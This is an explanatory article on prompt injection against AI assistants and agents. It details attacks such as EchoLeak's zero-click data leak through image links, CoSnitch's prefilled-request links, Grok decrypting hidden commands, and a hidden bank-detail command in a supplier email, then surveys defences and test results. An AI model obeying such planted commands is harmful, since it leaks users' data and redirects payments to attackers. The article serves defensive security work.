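Websites had a similar problem with databases. A program would build a database command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor had typed, such as a supplier's name. With the right punctuation, a visitor could end the name early and add a second command, which the database would also run. Developers call this SQL injection, after the language of the commands, and they solved it with parameterised queries. The program sends the command first, with a placeholder for the name, and sends the name separately. The database interprets the command before it receives the name, so it can only compare the name with its records, whatever the name contains.

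David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that many people who know web security expect prompt injection to work like SQL injection. David C argues that databases are designed to treat commands and data differently, and parameterised queries enforce that difference. A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no such difference to enforce, and prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

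David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into using permissions they don't have themselves. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and so recommends that developers make attacks harder, limit the damage, and consider whether to use a language model at all in a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

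The argument concerns current models and is not a proof, so someone may still design a model that handles instructions and data separately. I doubt that this would end the problem. The assistant has to understand a supplier's email and let it change the answer, whereas a database only has to check whether a supplier's name matches. Many emails also contain requests that the employee wants handled, so even a model that could always identify who wrote each sentence would have to decide which of the supplier's requests to act on.

 

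SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, by David C's account, and developers adopted safer defaults only after a decade of break-ins and leaks. Prompt injection may follow the same pattern, because companies are now adding language models to most kinds of software, often without designing for such attacks.

### Direct, indirect and triggered injection

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the command. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and described several ways to deliver it. An attacker can put text on a web page where a search will find it, send it by email, or trick users into pasting it. A short first command can also make the system fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

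Greshake and colleagues showed that when a user opened Bing's chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, beside a web page, it followed commands on the page that the user couldn't see. They compared reading retrieved text to running a stranger's program. They also expected attackers to encrypt commands to get them past filters, and to write commands that spread from one email assistant to the next.

A triggered injection, direct or indirect, plants a rule that does nothing until a certain phrase, event or condition appears, according to the security company CrowdStrike. The trigger can be the user's next reply, so the resulting action may look like something the user asked for. Deleting the injected text removes the rule unless the assistant has saved a copy.

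A hidden command can also take effect only for certain users. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* describes how xAI began adding each user's name, handle and region to Grok's input. A command hidden in a document could then change Grok's answers only for users in a chosen region, while everyone else, including a security team elsewhere, would see normal answers.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search an employee's mail and files. In January 2025 the firm Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack, which had to get past three safeguards.

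Microsoft ran a detector that looked for injected commands in incoming text. The attacker's email was worded as an ordinary business request to an employee, so the detector let it through. The employee didn't have to open it. When they later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. It then followed the email's instructions to put confidential details into a web address in its answer and not to mention the email.

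The second safeguard removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only links written in the usual format, and the attack used a different one. The link pointed to an image, which the employee's software would try to load automatically, sending the data with the request. The third safeguard allowed images only from approved sites. One of those was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received, so it passed the request on to the attacker, and the employee would have seen a broken image at most.

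Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Microsoft and Aim Security published the details in June. Customers didn't have to do anything, and there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft also began stripping some links and images from outside content and gave customers options to keep external messages away from Copilot. These changes make it harder for malicious emails to reach the model and for data to leak out, but they don't stop the model from following commands in a well-phrased email that reaches it.

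Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing a concrete data leak in a production system. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, considered it an extension of a leak he had already seen in a dozen products. EchoLeak's main advance was that it worked without any click, while the earlier leaks required the victim to click a link.

### The Copilot and Grok leaks of August 2026

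On 18 August 2026 Microsoft disclosed another Copilot flaw, which researchers at the security firm Varonis had discovered and named CoSnitch. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, the researchers asked Copilot for things it refused, then asked why it had refused. Its explanations helped them build a web link that opened Copilot with a request already filled in and ran the request immediately.

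A victim who clicked the link would therefore run the attacker's request while signed in. The request could send out what the victim had told Copilot, along with any mail, files and calendar entries the victim had connected. A related flaw let a web page plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory when Copilot summarised the page.

Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, so the fix took about eight months. Microsoft lists the problem as fully mitigated, with no known exploitation and nothing for users to do, but doesn't explain in its advisory what it changed.

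Reports differ on which product was affected. Microsoft names "Copilot Web", and Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* specifies the consumer edition. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) refers to an attack disclosed the same week, in which Microsoft 365 Copilot for enterprise leaked a password from a user's inbox. If this was the same flaw, a company checking whether it was exposed should rely on Microsoft's advisory.

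SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes the Grok leak, in which a researcher at the security firm Adversa put encrypted instructions and their key on a web page. When a user asked for a summary, Grok decrypted and followed the instructions, which were to assemble a supposed second key, really the user's chats and other personal data, and send it to the attacker's address. A filter that scans the page finds only scrambled characters, because the command isn't readable until the model decrypts it. Greshake and colleagues had anticipated this three years earlier. Adversa told xAI about the problem in June, but Ars Technica found that Grok was still leaking data on 20 August.

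Copilot's record suggests that fixing one attack route leaves others open. The Next Web lists two more one-click leaks that Varonis found, Reprompt in the personal version and SearchLeak in the enterprise search. Microsoft took about five months to patch Reprompt. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more methods on 5 December, together called ReLeak. Users of a hosted assistant should assume it may have a flaw that the vendor knows about but hasn't fixed.

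### Commands already on the open web

Researchers caused these leaks. To see what other people plant, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, as they report in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. After checking the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

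Few of these were attempts at theft. An injection could have several purposes, and the researchers counted them as follows:

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce garbage | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Expose visitors that are bots | 3,096 |
| Override the model's instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
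| Promote a product, source, site or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

In the crawl, website operators had planted about 81% of the injections on their own sites. Most were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display. 54 templates accounted for 95% of injections, so a simple filter would catch most of them.

The figure of 13 is reassuring about crude attacks, but the search could find only text containing a known phrase. The EchoLeak email was worded to avoid such phrases. An attacker who wants one company's price list also wouldn't need a public page and would email the company instead.

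A similar scan that Google published in April 2026 also found mostly pranks, search promotion and attempts to deter AI agents. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google gave no counts. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares this with work by the security firm Forcepoint, which found the same templates on several domains and took them as a sign of organised tools.

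In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security firm Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments.

### Defences that act on the model or its input

Marking the source of text is the easiest defence to add. Software puts an email between labels, and the system prompt instructs the model to treat anything between them as material to work on, never as an instruction. Software can also mark the whole text, for example by replacing every space with an unusual character. A forged end label then doesn't help the attacker, because the words after it still carry the mark. David C notes that Microsoft found such marking makes injection harder, and that even simple tags can help. However, the rest of the input also influences how the model treats the marked text, and an attacker can write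 text meant to outweigh the marks.

Developers can make the marks count for more by training the model to rank instructions by source. The system prompt usually comes first, then the user, then documents and tool results. The trainers take a system prompt s, a user's request u, a document d and the correct answer y. They insert a conflicting instruction a into the document, keep y as the correct answer, and adjust the model to minimise

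L = −Σ log p(y | s, u, d + a)

The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to answer as though the inserted instruction weren't there. The training also needs examples in which the user wants the model to follow instructions in a document, such as assembly steps. Without them, the model may learn to ignore useful instructions too.

A low loss shows that the model resists the examples its trainers thought of, but an attacker can look for one they didn't. Ranking also resolves only the conflicts that the model recognises. If an attacker uses an email to ask politely for a little more detail in the answer, as a colleague might, the model may not detect a conflict with what the user wants. Ranking also fails if the attacker's text is labelled with the wrong source. The CoSnitch link put an outsider's words where the user's request should have been, so even a model that ranked its sources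 perfectly would have given those words the user's authority.

To train a model on attack examples, testers or another model first search for text that the current model obeys. The developer adds these attacks to the training data with the right responses, retrains the model, and repeats the search. Each round makes the known attacks and similar ones less likely to work, but the next attacker can study the retrained model. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, accordingly describes indirect injection as a problem developers can't "solve" and move on from.

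The example assistant is built on an open-weight model, so attackers can download the original and practise on it in private. Fine-tuning on purchase records may also weaken the resistance to hidden commands that the original developer trained into the model, because the records contain no examples of ignoring them. The company should include some attack examples in its fine-tuning data.

A detector is a separate model that scores incoming text on how much it resembles an injection, and software blocks anything above a threshold. The detector has a single task, and the company can update it without retraining the assistant. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text, and error rates measured on old attacks may not hold for new ones. Google found that most of its first matches were harmless, many of them articles about prompt injection. David C is particularly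 wary of lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword a command in endless ways.

An attacker can get a command past a detector by wording it as normal business, as in EchoLeak, or by hiding it until the assistant decodes, translates or fetches the text, as in the Grok leak. Scanning the text again after that step would help catch hidden commands. Commands worded as normal business are harder to catch, because the same sentence may be a proper request in one email and an attack in another.

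Using several defences together is sensible, but their benefits don't simply multiply. If two defences each missed one attack in ten and their misses were independent, only one attack in a hundred would get past both. But an attacker who knows about the defences will write an attack to evade both, so the misses won't be independent. EchoLeak, for example, used a separate technique to bypass each of Microsoft's safeguards.

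### A supplier's email about new bank details

Suppose an email arrives from the address of the company's pump supplier. A visible paragraph announces a new bank account. Below it, white text on a white background contains an instruction for AI assistants to use the new account for all payments. An employee then asks the example assistant to draft this month's payments.

The mail software should first remove anything a person couldn't see, such as white text, tiny letters and hidden comments. It should keep the visible layout, because Khodayari and colleagues found that models obeyed injections less often when the input preserved the structure of the page. Hidden text in an email about payments is also a reason to have a person check the message before it goes through, although many legitimate newsletters contain hidden text too.

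The software then labels the rest with its sender and date and passes it to the model as a tool result, never as part of the system prompt or the employee's request. Employees can undo this by pasting an email into the chat, which gives the supplier's text the same authority as the employee's own request. A separate box for outside text would prevent that if employees used it. The company should also make sure no link can open the assistant and run a request automatically.

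The detector may well catch the line addressed to AI assistants if the clean-up missed it. It should let the visible paragraph through, because suppliers do change banks, and an honest notice can match a fraudulent one word for word. The model should draft the payment to the account in the supplier database and flag the announced change to the employee, so that someone can confirm it with the supplier. The company can fine-tune the model to do this on examples of both honest and fraudulent notices. A model that learned to ignore such emails would keep drafting payments to closed accounts.

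A triggered version of the email is harder to catch. The attacker could replace the hidden line with a visible sentence that applies only when somebody prepares a payment. An employee who asks for a summary on Monday sees nothing wrong, but the command takes effect on Friday, when the assistant drafts the payments with the email still in its input. Starting each task with a fresh input helps, though a search may retrieve the email again. Anyone checking a suspicious email should therefore use a test copy of the assistant with imitation tools and try the email with every kind of task the assistant performs.

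Because the company downloaded the model and runs it on its own machines, it must also keep these defences current itself. Microsoft's fixes for EchoLeak and CoSnitch reached customers without any action on their part, but here someone at the company has to follow reports of new attacks, update the detector, and decide when to take the assistant offline until a fix is ready.

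## Limiting what an accepted command can do

Training, labels and detectors make a model less likely to obey a hostile command, but an attacker who can send one email can usually send a hundred. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, on programming tasks where the material it read contained commands. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached about 99% by the hundredth, so some targets evidently resisted repeated attempts, but 63% is still too high for a purchasing company to accept.

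It is safer to assume that the model will obey some hostile commands and to limit what those commands can do. Microsoft's engineering article *Information-flow control* offers the rule of thumb that an attacker with a prompt injection can do anything the agent can do for its user. The damage therefore depends on the agent's permissions. If the example assistant could only search price lists and show the results to staff, an obeyed command could do little more than produce a wrong answer. Because the assistant can also send mail, an obeyed command can make it send a competitor every contract it can open. Limits on permissions also help contain ordinary mistakes and backdoors the company failed to find, because they work whatever made the model misbehave.

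### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. An attacker needs all three to get a command in, reach the private data and send it out. Almost anything can serve as the way out, even an image URL, as in EchoLeak.

In October 2025, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

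- A: it processes untrusted input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes something or communicates externally.

Willison's version covers only data theft, so a command to delete files or pay an invoice falls outside it, while Meta's property C includes such actions. Willison advises users to avoid the combination entirely, but Meta permits all three properties if a person approves the agent's actions or another reliable check is in place. Meta also lets an agent switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. For example, an agent can browse the web without access to internal systems, then lose its ability to communicate before it gets access to them.

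In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objected to Meta's diagram marking the combination of A and C as "safe". An agent with no private data can still do harm, such as deleting a public catalogue, if a hostile web page controls what it changes. Meta does describe the rule as a supplement to older principles such as least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs.

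The example assistant breaks both rules in nearly every session, and purchasing seems to require it. To negotiate, a buyer has to read one supplier's quote, compare it with a confidential one and reply. A company that wants help with that job needs to keep the three abilities separate within one system.

### Designs that enforce limits outside the model

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

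One way to limit what a malicious command can do is to have the agent commit to a plan before it reads any untrusted data. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss, the model plans to read the calendar and then email the result to the boss's address. Ordinary software runs only those steps, so a command in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient. It can still change the text of the email, because the model writes that after reading the calendar.

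A stricter design, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never receives outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools. It puts its answer, such as a supplier's email address, into a variable, which the privileged model refers to by name without receiving the contents. Ordinary software inserts the contents when the tool runs. Malicious instructions in the outside text therefore never reach a model that can use tools, although the attacker may still choose what goes into the variable.

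Software can limit what an accepted command can do by restricting the form of the model's answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose collecting a month's invoices by giving each file to a separate quarantined model that can answer only whether the file is an invoice. At worst, a malicious file is wrongly added to the list of invoices.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds a record of where each value came from. The privileged model writes a short program, and an interpreter runs it. In simplified form, the interpreter labels every value v with its sources, S(v), and the people who may read it, R(v). A value computed from a and b inherits the restrictions on both:

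S(v) = S(a) ∪ S(b)

R(v) = R(a) ∩ R(b)

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy might require that an account number come only from the supplier database, or that every recipient of an email belong to R(v) for its text. In Microsoft's example of the rule about readers, Alex's agent reads an email from Priya with sales figures that only Alex and Priya may see, then an email from Marco. A reply that draws on both has the readers {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco on its own, whether the cause is an attack or an honest mistake.

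Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test set for agents, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection within its threat model succeeded, but CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Unlike a detector, CaMeL can guarantee that untrusted content won't add an action to the program or put a value into a tool call when the policy forbids it, even if the attacker completely fools the quarantined model.

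The guarantee doesn't cover whether what people read is true, so a poisoned document can still produce a misleading summary. It also depends on correct labels, and an employee can make them wrong by pasting a supplier's email into a request. Some tasks need outside text to decide the action, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if the sender of an email asks for one. In those cases, CaMeL falls back on asking the user.

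Information can also leak through the steps a program takes. Suppose a program visits a supplier's website only if that supplier's price is the lowest. The supplier can tell from the visit that its price is the lowest, even though no confidential figure left the company. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated two side channels against their own system.

CaMeL trusts the privileged model. If that model were backdoored, it could write a malicious program when the employee's request happened to contain the trigger. For routine jobs, the purchasing company's programmers can write the programs themselves and let the model only choose among them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this the action-selector pattern.

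### Successors and deployments in 2026

A simpler defence is to take tools away from the agent. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses a proof checker to establish when this works. It compares the agent with a hypothetical copy that runs the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted content. The agent is secure if an attacker using an injection can tell apart two values of a secret only when the attacker could also do so by dealing with the copy. For example, if an assistant's job is to send its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an injection that extracts the calendar reveals nothing extra, but one that extracts a password-reset code does.

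Dongol proved that an agent meets this standard if, by the time it first reads untrusted content, software has permanently withdrawn every tool an injection could call. If the software locks the mail tool only after the agent has read the email, an injected command can run before the lock takes effect. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single tool call, that secrets don't affect when the model obeys, and that the attacker can't see the exact timing of each step. The proof covers only leaks, not harms such as a payment to the wrong account, and an agent that could do nothing would also meet the standard.

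Mistakes in the software that tracks labels can undo such guarantees. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) addresses this by running agents in an interpreter whose security theorems have been checked by a computer.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES, a label-tracking system, in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. In its example, an agent reads a bug report that contains a command, obeys it and opens a file of passwords. The file is labeled "private", so the software blocks the agent from posting the passwords in a public comment. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the system treats its output as trusted and public, so it can miss malicious commands or private data from that tool. One untrusted item also makes the rest of the session untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops that item.

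Microsoft also worked with GitHub to add labels to GitHub's tool server, which treats material from private projects as trusted. That default would be wrong for the purchasing company's document store, because it contains attachments from suppliers.

Other systems check tool calls without tracking where values came from. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds agent-security tools, tested one called Progent on a small open-weight model. It cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to bypass Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time, though they acknowledge that this attack may have been weak. Progent also cut task completion under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, which many users would find hard to accept.

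Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking are harder to protect. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the two-model design for them and keeps up to 57% of the performance of leading models. The plan has to contain branches, such as what to click if a cookie notice appears. An attacker can't add a branch, but can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice to steer the agent to a malicious site. The adapted design leaves out CaMeL's checks on values because the same click may open a tab or send money.

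*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) restores checks by inspecting the web requests and tool calls that clicks produce. Their system, COBRA, stopped all 199 attack cases in their own benchmark and wrongly blocked 4 of 138 harmless ones. In the tests most like the email about new bank details, the attacker changed one value in an action the user had authorised. These attacks succeeded 96% of the time against both an ordinary agent and the earlier two-model system.

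COBRA asks the user for a critical value if neither the request nor an authorised source supplies it. In a follow-up test, the agent completed 10 of 11 tasks when users supplied the value. When users told it to use the record on file instead, it completed none of the 11 and stopped safely each time. With Sonnet 5 in both roles, COBRA completed 38.8% of 361 computer tasks, compared with 51.0% for an ordinary agent using the same model. In one of 30 cases that people checked by hand, the model that writes COBRA's restrictions wrote one that allowed an unauthorised operation.

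### Ordinary controls and their weak points

Older security controls also limit the damage, and most companies can apply them sooner. In its AI security guidance, Japan's communications ministry (2026) recommends running the software that carries out a model's requests without administrator rights. With a read-only database account, for example, a command to alter records fails no matter what the model writes. The ministry also recommends restricting access to stored documents according to each user's rights. In the case of the example assistant, an attacker could then steal only what one employee can read, though a senior buyer may be able to read nearly every contract.

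A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files and programs an agent can reach. The security company Sophos describes agents whose sandboxes stay off until the user enables them. One is OpenClaw, which became very popular in early 2026 and whose sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary", according to its documentation. Even a perfect sandbox protects only the machine. It would not stop an assistant whose job includes sending email from sending a harmful one, because that looks like normal work.

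Allowing outbound connections only to approved addresses closes many routes for stolen data. However, The Hacker News (2026) reports that an agent in a messaging app can leak data through a link in its reply as soon as it sends it, without any click, because the app fetches a preview of the link. Attackers can also misuse an approved site. In another test by Zingrillo and colleagues, a list of approved sites stopped all five attacks that contacted a different site but none of the 14 that performed an unauthorised operation on the same site. Also listing the operations permitted on each site stopped all 19.

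Human confirmation is the usual last resort, and its value depends on what the person approves. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves the next use of the mail tool, and an injected command uses that approval to send private data. If the user approves the exact message and recipient, only that message can go out. Even then, an attacker may hide data in invisible characters, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out.

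People also get used to approving requests. Meta cautions about users who blindly confirm warnings, and Microsoft argues that frequent approvals make people less vigilant, though neither gives a rate. Suppose a buyer sees 60 requests a day and one in 10,000 is hostile. On average, the buyer would approve harmless requests for about eight months before seeing a hostile one. Vendors are already asking for approval less often. Willison notes that in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", which needs fewer approvals, the default for several paid plans of its programming agent, Claude Code. The company should require confirmation only for a few serious actions and show the reviewer where each value came from.

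To be useful after an attack, logs should record the values in each tool call, where those values came from and who approved the call. But a log that stores whole emails also stores any commands hidden in them, which may take effect again if another AI system reads the log. Staff can cancel a payment draft, and they can restore a deleted file if the assistant's credentials don't give it access to the backup. Sent email usually can't be recalled, so outgoing mail needs a delay, perhaps of ten minutes, with somebody watching the queue.

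### Add-on tools and skills

Companies often extend an agent with tools and skills that strangers wrote. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that gives an agent a new ability. Tools usually connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. The model may read a tool's description before it opens any email or web page, so a command in the description looks like part of the company's own setup. An attacker can also give a malicious tool the name of an approved one, or change a tool after the company has approved it.

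On 9 June 2026, China's computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, warned about malicious AI agent skills. *China sounds alarm over AI 'skills' that evade guard rails* (Chang, 2026) reports that the warning concerned a grey market in skills advertised as able to bypass models' safety rules or mine cryptocurrency. CNCERT said users risked data leaks, account suspensions and legal trouble, and advised them to get skills only through official channels, grant few permissions and revoke access they no longer need. Guavy's *China's CNCERT Warns of Malicious AI Agent Skill Packages*, a short news item, adds that one skill, "godmode", contained several attack modules.

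This warning mostly concerns people who were looking for forbidden abilities, so it gives little evidence of how often ordinary business tools contain hidden commands. CNCERT's March warning about OpenClaw is more relevant to the purchasing company's problem. It covered malicious skills in public repositories and, according to TechNode (2026), plugin poisoning and weak default settings. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) also calls skills the latest entry point for attackers.

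The best-documented case involves a legitimate tool, in which a search for malicious code would have found nothing. In 2025, researchers showed that an outsider could steal private data through GitHub's official MCP server, which lets agents work with software projects. The outsider posted an issue in a public project, asking for information from a private one. An agent working for someone with access to both projects read the issue, fetched the information and published it. Willison points out that this one tool supplied the whole trifecta.

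Vetting therefore has to cover what a tool makes possible as well as whether its maker is honest. The purchasing company could proceed as follows:

1. Check whether an approved tool already does the job. If not, get the new one from its original maker.
2. Read every script, instruction and description in the form the model will receive, including characters that don't display.
3. Write down which of Meta's three properties the tool has, and which the assistant would have once it is connected.
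4. Test it in isolation, as for a downloaded model, and record every connection it makes.
5. Give it its own credentials with the least access that works.
6. Save a hash of the approved files and descriptions, turn off automatic updates, and repeat the review when anything changes.
7. Remove the tool and cancel its credentials when nobody uses it any more.

COBRA applies the sixth step automatically by rejecting any description whose hash has changed. A tool that runs on its maker's server can still change its behaviour while its description stays the same. In 13 of 1,223 cases in a public benchmark of poisoned tools, COBRA couldn't stop the harm because the legitimate and malicious versions received identical calls. Running tools on the company's own machines reduces this risk.

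### Redesigning the example assistant

The company can apply most of this without building a full version of CaMeL:

| Permission | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier emails and web pages | The main model reads them in full | A quarantined model without tools reads them and returns answers in a fixed format |
| Contracts and price lists | Every document, whoever asks | Only documents that the employee may open |
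| Outgoing mail | Any text to any address | An employee approves the exact text and recipient; software blocks one supplier's data from going to another |
| Payments | Drafts any amount to any account | Supplies a supplier number and order number; software fills in the account and checks the amount |
| Internet connections | Any address | Approved sites and operations only; answers can't load images or link previews |
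| New tools | Any developer can add one | Vetted tools only |

Suppose the hidden command in the email about the pump supplier's new bank account gets past the clean-up, the labels and the detector, and an employee then asks for this month's payment drafts.

In the original version, the assistant searches the mail, reads the command and puts the attacker's account number into every draft. The clerk who releases payments would probably notice eighty suppliers sharing one account. A cleverer attacker would change only the pump supplier's account, so the clerk would see one new number and an email explaining it. The attacker could also use the command to make the assistant mail out a rival's price list, which nobody would check.

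In the redesigned version, the employee's request starts a program that the company's developers wrote. The program lists approved invoices, matches them to orders and drafts each payment by supplier number. It never opens the email, and the payment tool has no field where a model could enter an account number.

The quarantined model reads the email separately, when the mail system sorts incoming messages. Even if it follows the command, it can return only a supplier number and a category from a fixed list. If it returns "bank details changed", software creates a task for an employee to telephone the supplier on the number already in the database. The model cannot send out the price list because it has no access to the list and no mail tool.

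The attacker can still make the quarantined model classify the notice as advertising, which would hide it from staff. A fraudster gains little from this, but the same error with a genuine notice would send money to a closed account. An employee might also skip the telephone call and enter the attacker's account in the database, and every later draft would then pass the software's checks. Two people should approve each change of bank details, and at least one of them should make the call.

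## Testing whether the protection works

The redesign should stop the fraudulent notice about bank details, but the company won't know until somebody attacks the finished system. The test has to measure how often attacks succeed, how much ordinary work still gets done, and how often the defences block something harmless. Any of these figures alone can be misleading. For example, an assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, but it does no useful work.

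### Attack success, useful work and false alarms

Let p be the attack success rate for a single attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a probability p = 1% of succeeding, the chance that at least one of n = 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A vendor could therefore truthfully say that its product stops 99% of attacks, even though an attacker who sends a hundred emails would probably get through.

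Real attempts are rarely independent, as the repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 showed. VentureBeat quotes figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from its system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. When the model worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success had reached only 78.6% by the 200th attempt, well below what the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from each failure can raise the rate above the prediction. Because a calculation from the single-attempt rate can be wrong in either direction, testers should make the repeated attempts and count the successes.

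Even if every attack in a test fails, the true success rate may be above zero. By a standard rule of thumb, if n independent attempts all fail, the true rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 attempts with no successes, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. The result applies only to attacks like the ones in the test.

To measure useful work, the tester gives the assistant the same ordinary tasks with and without attacks in the material it reads, and counts how many it completes each time. The counts show how much the defence interferes with the assistant's work when there are no attacks, and whether an attacker who can't steal anything can still stop purchasing.

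The rarer attacks are, the larger the share of a detector's alarms that are false. Suppose a detector catches 99% of hostile documents and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In a million documents that include 10 hostile ones, it would catch about 10 hostile documents and flag about 10,000 clean ones. Only about one alarm in a thousand would be real, which would make the detector unusable for a large mail provider.

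The purchasing company might cope with the false alarms, because 1% of 200 attachments is only two a week. But if hostile documents were equally rare there, the employee who checks the alarms would wait nearly ten years for a real one, and would probably stop reading carefully long before then.

### AgentDojo and the US hijacking evaluation

*AgentDojo* (2024), by Debenedetti and colleagues, who later built CaMeL, is the test set that shaped this field. It simulates an office with email and a calendar, a bank, a travel agency and a team chat. Each test pairs a user's task, such as summarising unread emails, with a hostile one, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. The hostile text sits where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 security tests, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in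 Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations.

After each run, AgentDojo uses ordinary software to check whether the model sent the email or moved the money, so nobody has to interpret what the model wrote. But Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged that its attacks were relatively simple.

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an evaluation of agent hijacking that used AgentDojo to test an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest attack designed for the evaluation succeeded 81% of the time. Repeating attacks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. Eric (2026), who writes about AI security on the Taiwanese site iThome, concludes from the evaluation that testers should report results for each task as well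 as the average, and should allow for attackers who can try again.

These figures are out of date because the model is old and developers have trained newer ones against many such attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models scored so well on commonly used robustness tests that the tests could no longer be used to compare them. OpenAI responded by training GPT-Red, a model that searches for new attacks.

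Newer test sets are also closer to real work. *StepGuard* (2026) describes one of them, AgentDyn, which has longer tasks in which some third-party instructions are helpful, so an agent that ignores every instruction in outside content does badly. This makes it suitable for testing agents that handle purchasing, where a supplier's email may legitimately ask the buyer to quote an order number.

Defences that looked strong on fixed tests have often failed against adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues reported this in October 2025 for twelve published defences.

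### Results for recent models

Public competitions resemble adaptive attacks more closely than fixed tests do, because participants keep changing their attacks until something works. The security company Gray Swan runs the best-known one, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, with the UK AI Security Institute and several leading developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week round with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models from 2025, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

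Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Despite the low rate on Claude Opus 4.5, participants succeeded against it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times in 2026, most recently in August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In October, Kahn reported on a new version for agents with $300,000 in prizes (*AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, 2026).

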